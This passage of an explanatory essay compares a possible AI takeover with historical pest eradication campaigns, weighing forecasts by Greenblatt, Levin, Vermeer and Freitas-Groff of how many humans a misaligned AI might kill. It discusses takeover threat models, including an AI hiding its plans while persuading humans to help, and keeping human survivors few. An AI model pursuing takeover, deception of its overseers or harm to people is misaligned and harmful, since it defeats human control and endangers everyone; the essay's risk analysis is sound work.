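15% + 5% + 4% ≈ 25%

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings average deaths to

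25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 50%

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85% estimate that the AIs would care at least a little about humans. One reader put the chance at only 10% to 15%. If Greenblatt had started from 12% and kept his 20% chance that a small motivation fails, the chance of people surviving the expansion because the AIs cared would fall from about 70% to about 10%. Most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Soares about extinction is over this number, and neither has much evidence for his estimate. Greenblatt doubts that it should change what anyone does, since a takeover would leave humans powerless even if most of them lived.

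### Levin's reply

John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that AI is unlikely to kill around half of humanity. He expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction.

One of his reasons is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, people would not just wait to see how many survived. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would kill them to end the threat. For billions to die and the rest to live, the AI would have to care enough to spare the survivors but not enough to avoid killing everyone else, and the survivors would have to cause it no trouble.

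Levin also thinks human defences would fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. Once electricity, medicine and food supplies broke down, people would be much easier to kill. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. Finally, he doubts a dangerous AI would carefully weigh what it would give up by keeping people alive, because current models that defy humans often seem confused or malicious rather than coldly rational.

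The eradication record gives some support for expecting extreme outcomes, with evidence including Barrett and Hoel's result on disease control and the recovery of the rats on Henderson. But wars and epidemics have often killed a tenth or a third of a population and then ended, usually because the stronger side got what it wanted or the disease ran out of people to infect. An AI might also stop once people no longer threatened it.

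Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over, so they aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's. If AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average.

He doesn't explain how he reached the 89%, but it matches a simple calculation. If every future with more than 1% deaths involves a takeover, and half of all people die on average in the middle group, the result is

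(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

If that is what he did, nearly all the futures with few deaths are ones without a takeover. His forecast would then give very little probability to an AI taking control and sparing nearly everyone, which Greenblatt and Christiano consider plausible. Levin's arguments about resistance and failing defences apply much less to an AI so far ahead that it could take power without a fight than to one that people have a chance of stopping.

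### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) examines whether an AI could wipe out humanity and sets aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was definitely an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

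Vermeer and his colleagues considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, while the other two could in principle cause extinction if an AI overcame very large practical obstacles. These findings did not fully support their hypothesis. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible.

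The Henderson campaign failed because a few rats survived, and an AI trying to wipe out humans would face the same difficulty. Vermeer notes that killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 5,000 people out of about eight billion, an attack could miss no more than one person in 1.6 million, whereas about one rat in 1,070 survived the poison on Henderson. People would also know they were under attack, and some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to keep looking for survivors long after society had collapsed.

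Vermeer's team identified four capabilities an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade humans to help while hiding its plans, and keep itself running without humans. Vermeer thinks someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and he supports AI safety research. But he opposes stopping AI development altogether because people would lose its benefits.

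Vermeer's critics object that an AI would probably take control first and need not hurry afterwards. The Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, because its leaders saw no point in resisting further. An AI that had taken power could then kill the remaining humans over decades, by any method. That would still count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition, which allows 300 years. Vermeer's analysis is therefore a better guide to a sudden attack than to what might follow a takeover.

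Soares would also reject the first of the four requirements, since in his account people die as a side effect. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios did not include an AI that rebuilt the planet's surface for its own industry. If the rebuilding left Earth unable to support life, the AI would not have to hunt for scattered survivors. An AI able to rebuild the surface would also meet Vermeer's last requirement, and once it could run its own power stations and factories, it would have much less reason to keep humans for their work.

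## How far pests and pest controllers resemble humans and AI

How much the eradication record bears on an AI takeover depends on how closely humans resemble pests and AI resembles the people who kill them, though they don't have to match in every way. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the example of arguing that governments should regulate AI, as they do cigarettes, because it might do more harm than good. For that argument, AI and cigarettes need to be alike only in the ways that justify regulation. With pests, the relevant features are those that affected how difficult or expensive removal was, or how much people wanted it.

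### Humans as a target

Humans breed slowly, which makes them much more vulnerable than rats. The table shows the share of a population that a cull must kill each year to shrink it, calculated using Bomford and O'Brien's rule. It also shows how long the survivors would take to recover if a cull killed 99.9% of the population and then stopped, which is ln(1,000)/ln(1 + r) years at a yearly growth rate of r. The figures for humans assume 3% growth a year, which is faster than the world's population has ever grown.

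| Population | Yearly growth | Share to kill each year | Years to recover from a 99.9% kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown rats with plenty of food | 2,500% | 96% | 2 |
| Feral goats | 75% | 43% | 12 |
| Feral horses | 20% | 17% | 38 |
| Humans | 3% | 3% | 234 |

*Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size*, a comparison of mammals, birds and dinosaurs, cites studies that link having few offspring to a higher risk of extinction in mammals. The studies cover both living mammals and those that died out in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago.

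Large brains may partly make up for this. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer et al., 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Relative to body size, the survivors' brains were 53% larger on average after allowing for differences between major groups, such as elephants and primates, and 14% larger in a model that took fuller account of how closely the species were related. Large-brained mammals tend to breed slowly, which could easily have produced the opposite result. Dembitzer et al. suggest that cleverer animals coped better with hunters and a changing climate. This is only mild encouragement, because humans facing an AI takeover would no longer be the cleverer side.

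Humans are also easy to find. Goats on Isabela hid in lava tunnels, but most people live in towns that are lit up at night and carry phones that reveal their location. People also depend on shared supplies of power, water and food, so an attacker could kill many of them without finding them. Rats in Alberta were similarly vulnerable because they could not survive the winter without people's buildings. But some communities grow their own food far from any city, and they would be as hard to eradicate as the last goats. Vermeer, in Scientific American, expects that people would move as far as the poles to escape an unbearable climate.

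Unlike pests, humans would understand what was happening to them. Goats learned to hide from helicopters, but they didn't understand the hunts well enough to disrupt them. People could sabotage an AI's equipment, warn each other and plan where to hide, so removing them would take more resources. They could also bargain, for example over electricity, which Brennan-Marquez thinks an AGI might agree to share.

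The same abilities give an AI more reason to want humans gone. The rats on South Georgia could never have threatened the people who poisoned them, but people could build a rival AI, a danger Soares raises in *But why would the AI kill us?*. This motive may be weaker than it looks, because people would need advanced chips and a great deal of electricity to build a rival, and an AI could guard chip factories and power stations much more easily than it could watch eight billion people. Guarding these sites might take so little effort that eradicating humans would save the AI almost no work.

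### Would partial extermination last?

Levin expects AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. The recovery of the rats on Henderson Island seems to support this view, since the 70 or so that survived an eradication campaign soon restored the population to its full size.

The rats recovered partly because people had left. Amos and colleagues explain that nobody could search the whole island after the baiting, because the vegetation was too thick and keeping a ship and two helicopters there would have cost too much. Slight genetic differences among the rats caught later suggest that a few pockets of survivors bred separately before spreading out. With fewer than ten survivors, inbreeding and the difficulty of finding a mate might have slowed the recovery.

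An AI that had taken over would have no need to leave, and if the human population grew 3% a year, the AI would have more than two centuries to notice the recovery. It could therefore keep a small population small for a long time without much further killing. A few thousand scattered survivors would also be less of a threat, because they could not run a chip industry. Killing most people could remove most of the AI's reason for killing the rest, whereas a few surviving rats can undo a whole eradication campaign.

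Partial survival is therefore probably more stable for humans than for rats, at least if the AI's motive is fear of a rival. An AI that wanted the land would have no such reason to stop. Even on Henderson, rats still live on the island 15 years after the failed baiting.

### AI as a pest controller

In six of the 13 main cases compared earlier, people killed one species to protect wild animals and plants. They sometimes took great care to protect those species. *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation* describes the poisoning of Pacific rats in 1998 on Codfish Island, off southern New Zealand. The island had the largest population of kākāpō, an endangered flightless parrot, and the team first moved all of them to another island, except one bird they couldn't find. The year before, the team had cleared rats from a smaller island so that Codfish's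 fernbirds could have a second habitat. Trials elsewhere had shown that bait dropped from the air killed many fernbirds, so the team used bait stations across the 37 hectares where fernbirds were most common.

The team killed the rats because it cared about other animals. Likewise, an AI that cared about something humans were harming, other than themselves, could be more dangerous to humans than an indifferent AI.

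An AI with a conservationist's values might see humans much as conservationists see rats on an island. Like those rats, humans are newcomers everywhere outside Africa, and there is evidence that they reduced the wildlife they found. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses DNA from 139 surviving species of large animals to reconstruct their past numbers. It finds that 91% of the species declined, and that the spread of humans explains the pattern better than climate does. The total number of large animals fell by an estimated 92% to 95% over 50,000 years.

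The conservationists did not want rats to disappear from the world. An AI that followed their example might clear people from large areas and leave them alone elsewhere, which would prevent extinction but still kill or displace a great many people. It could also tell humans what to stop doing, which nobody could do with rats. If it objected to farming animals, for example, it could close the farms. Concern for others leads to eradication mainly when there is no easier way to prevent the harm.

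#### What held people back

Disagreement among people protected some goats in the Galápagos and *Aedes aegypti* in the United States. AIs might disagree less, because thousands of copies of one model could share aims. AIs from different companies might still have different aims, but those differences could lead to the kind of war Christiano fears.

Short budgets and fading interest also saved some pests, or let them return. An AI would not face elections or depend on donors, and it might plan over centuries. In the decision rule for pest campaigns, this patience means a low discount rate, which gives more weight to gains and losses far in the future. It therefore favours eradication if keeping the target costs more each year than it is worth, and sparing the target if it is worth more than it costs.

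People were also careful with poison because they and their animals live where they would use it. *Climate oscillation and the invasion of alien species influence the oceanic distribution*, a study of seabirds in the Indian Ocean, describes attempts to remove rats from the Chagos Archipelago. Three succeeded on small islands and one failed on another. According to the study, removing rats from the largest island, Diego Garcia, is likely to be particularly complex and expensive because people live there. An AI doesn't eat or breathe, so it could accept environmental damage that people never would. But at first it would need people to maintain its power supply and make its chips, so wrecking human society then would also harm the AI.

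#### Humans are building the AI

One of the biggest differences in humans' favour is that people are designing AI, whereas rats had no influence over what people wanted. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer calls the comparison with ants "very much broken", partly because AI is a human creation.

Conitzer still finds the comparison useful for a limited purpose, and imagines that ants could somehow choose what humans want. In one of his stories, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside ant colonies to spear them. In another, humans may only do things that ants can recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop a drug against the fungus killing it. He concludes that it would be hard to give sensible instructions to a far more capable mind, even one that obeyed them.

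Christiano thinks that if an AI had even slight concern for humans, it could be enough to save them, and the makers of a misaligned AI might still have given it that much.

People also get to study weaker AIs before they face stronger ones. Dembitzer and colleagues note that animals that had never met humans may have been more likely to die out, even under light hunting. By contrast, according to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the AI systems of the time could not make humanity lose control. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so this warning period may not last.

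### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past events used to estimate the chance of a new one. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) uses this method to estimate the chance that AGI will cause human extinction.

One of his classes is the arrival of a species much more capable than those already present, and his first example is humans. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals) died out soon after people arrived, as did 67% of megafauna genera. Another estimate is that 16% of all mammal species will be extinct within a century.

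Freitas-Groff then allows that humans may be exceptional. There are eight species of great ape, including humans, and as far as he knows the other seven have caused no extinctions. Dividing 50% by eight gives an average of 6.25% per species, and dividing it by the 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters had no effect.

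The estimates in this class for the first 50 years after AGI range from 0 to 67%. The summary gives their weighted arithmetic mean as 6.69% and their weighted geometric mean as 0.524%. The main text gives higher figures, 8.24% and 0.907%.

The two means differ so much because they treat extreme values differently. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates, so a few large ones dominate it. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean from odds, p/(1 − p), which he multiplies together before taking the root. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of 67% and 0.1% is about 34%. The geometric mean of their odds is

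√(2.03 × 0.001) ≈ 0.045

which is a probability of about 4%. Small estimates pull this mean down strongly, and a single zero would reduce it to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value.

Dividing by the number of ape species is reasonable for estimating the risk from building AGI, since some AGIs might never gain much power. It makes less sense for estimating what happens after a takeover, because humans are the only ape species that has taken over. The undivided figures of 16% to 67% are more relevant there, but they are weak evidence about an AI takeover because they come from a single case.

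#### Why the choice of class matters

Freitas-Groff's other classes yield very different estimates. The arithmetic mean is 3.94% for inventions that once seemed threatening and 2.29% for serious defects in products. For known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, it is 0.00539%, about 1,200 times lower than for capable species. Depending on how he combines the classes, the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six. He points out that the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

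The answer also depends on which animals we compare with humans. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, find that 46 of 57 species (81%) of plant-eating mammals weighing at least a tonne had died out by the year 1000. They conclude that humans were the main cause. Very few mammal species weighing between one and nine kilograms died out over the same period. Most adult humans weigh more than 45 kilograms, a common threshold for megafauna, and humans breed slowly, as large mammals generally do. But they are much more intelligent than giant sloths were. Other human species, such as Neanderthals, might be a closer match, but it is unclear how far modern humans caused their extinction.

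Extinction also isn't the only bad outcome. Freitas-Groff's average estimates are that AGI would control about 16% to 26% of humanity's current resources and that the chance of extinction is 0.03% to 4%. Similarly, most of the surviving large animal species now exist in far smaller numbers.

#### Unwanted species and weaker species

The class of all weaker species includes plankton, mammoths and the rats on South Georgia. People ignored the plankton, hunted the mammoths for food and set out to kill every rat. Let T mean that a stronger party decides to remove a weaker one. The chance of extinction is then

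P(T) × P(extinction if T) + P(not T) × P(extinction if not T)

The 59 vertebrate species that people have tried to remove from islands make up about 0.08% of all known vertebrates. Even if all of them had died out worldwide, the extinction rate among all vertebrates would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. That overall rate therefore provides almost no evidence about what happens to a species after people decide to remove it.

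Suppose, for illustration, that humans have a 50% chance of extinction if an AI targets them and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If they are as unlikely as the average vertebrate to be targeted, their overall chance of extinction is about 10%. If they have a 30% chance of being targeted, it rises to 22%. Brennan-Marquez's argument depends on humans being about as likely to be targeted as the average species, but they are much more likely than plankton to get in an AI's way.

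Being a target does not make extinction certain either. Rats, goats, screwworms and the mosquitoes that people tried to eradicate all survive somewhere, because most campaigns aimed to clear only one region. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, survived only in Tasmania, where the government paid bounties on more than 2,000 of them between 1888 and 1909 to protect sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936, though disease and habitat loss probably contributed to the extinction. Humans are more like rats than thylacines in this respect because they live on every continent, but an AI takeover would by definition reach every place they live.

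### The objection that analogies settle nothing

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% if it were based on a different set of past accidents, but it would still be accurate enough to use. Political events are harder to match with past cases, and extinction from AI is harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor mention animal extinction as one of the reference classes people have tried, and say it provides no information about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

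Freitas-Groff's results support much of this objection, since changing the class can change his estimate a thousandfold. People can also choose a comparison to suit their conclusion, such as a pet chimpanzee to make AI sound dangerous or a golden retriever to make it sound safe.

Freitas-Groff accepts that the two sides can keep answering each other with rival reference classes, which critics call "reference-class tennis". He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. He treats the results as a starting point that people should adjust using other arguments.

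*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts more generally, partly because they let others check who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such checks work for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts.

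More evidence about pests would not end the disagreement. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that with asteroids, enough data can bring people to the same estimate whatever they believed at first. With AI, people start with different ideas of what is being built. Someone who expects AI to treat humans as people treat plankton could accept every figure about rats without changing their mind.

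These are good reasons not to turn the success rate of pest campaigns into a probability of human extinction, but weaker reasons to ignore the campaigns. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which surveys 55 analogies for AI, recommends using them more reflectively, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past events can offer qualitative insights. The campaigns are also relevant to a narrower question than the one Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, which is what a powerful agent does with a weaker population once it is in control. Some arguments for optimism on that question rest on general claims about how the strong treat the weak, and a few well-documented exceptions can disprove such claims without any estimate of probability.
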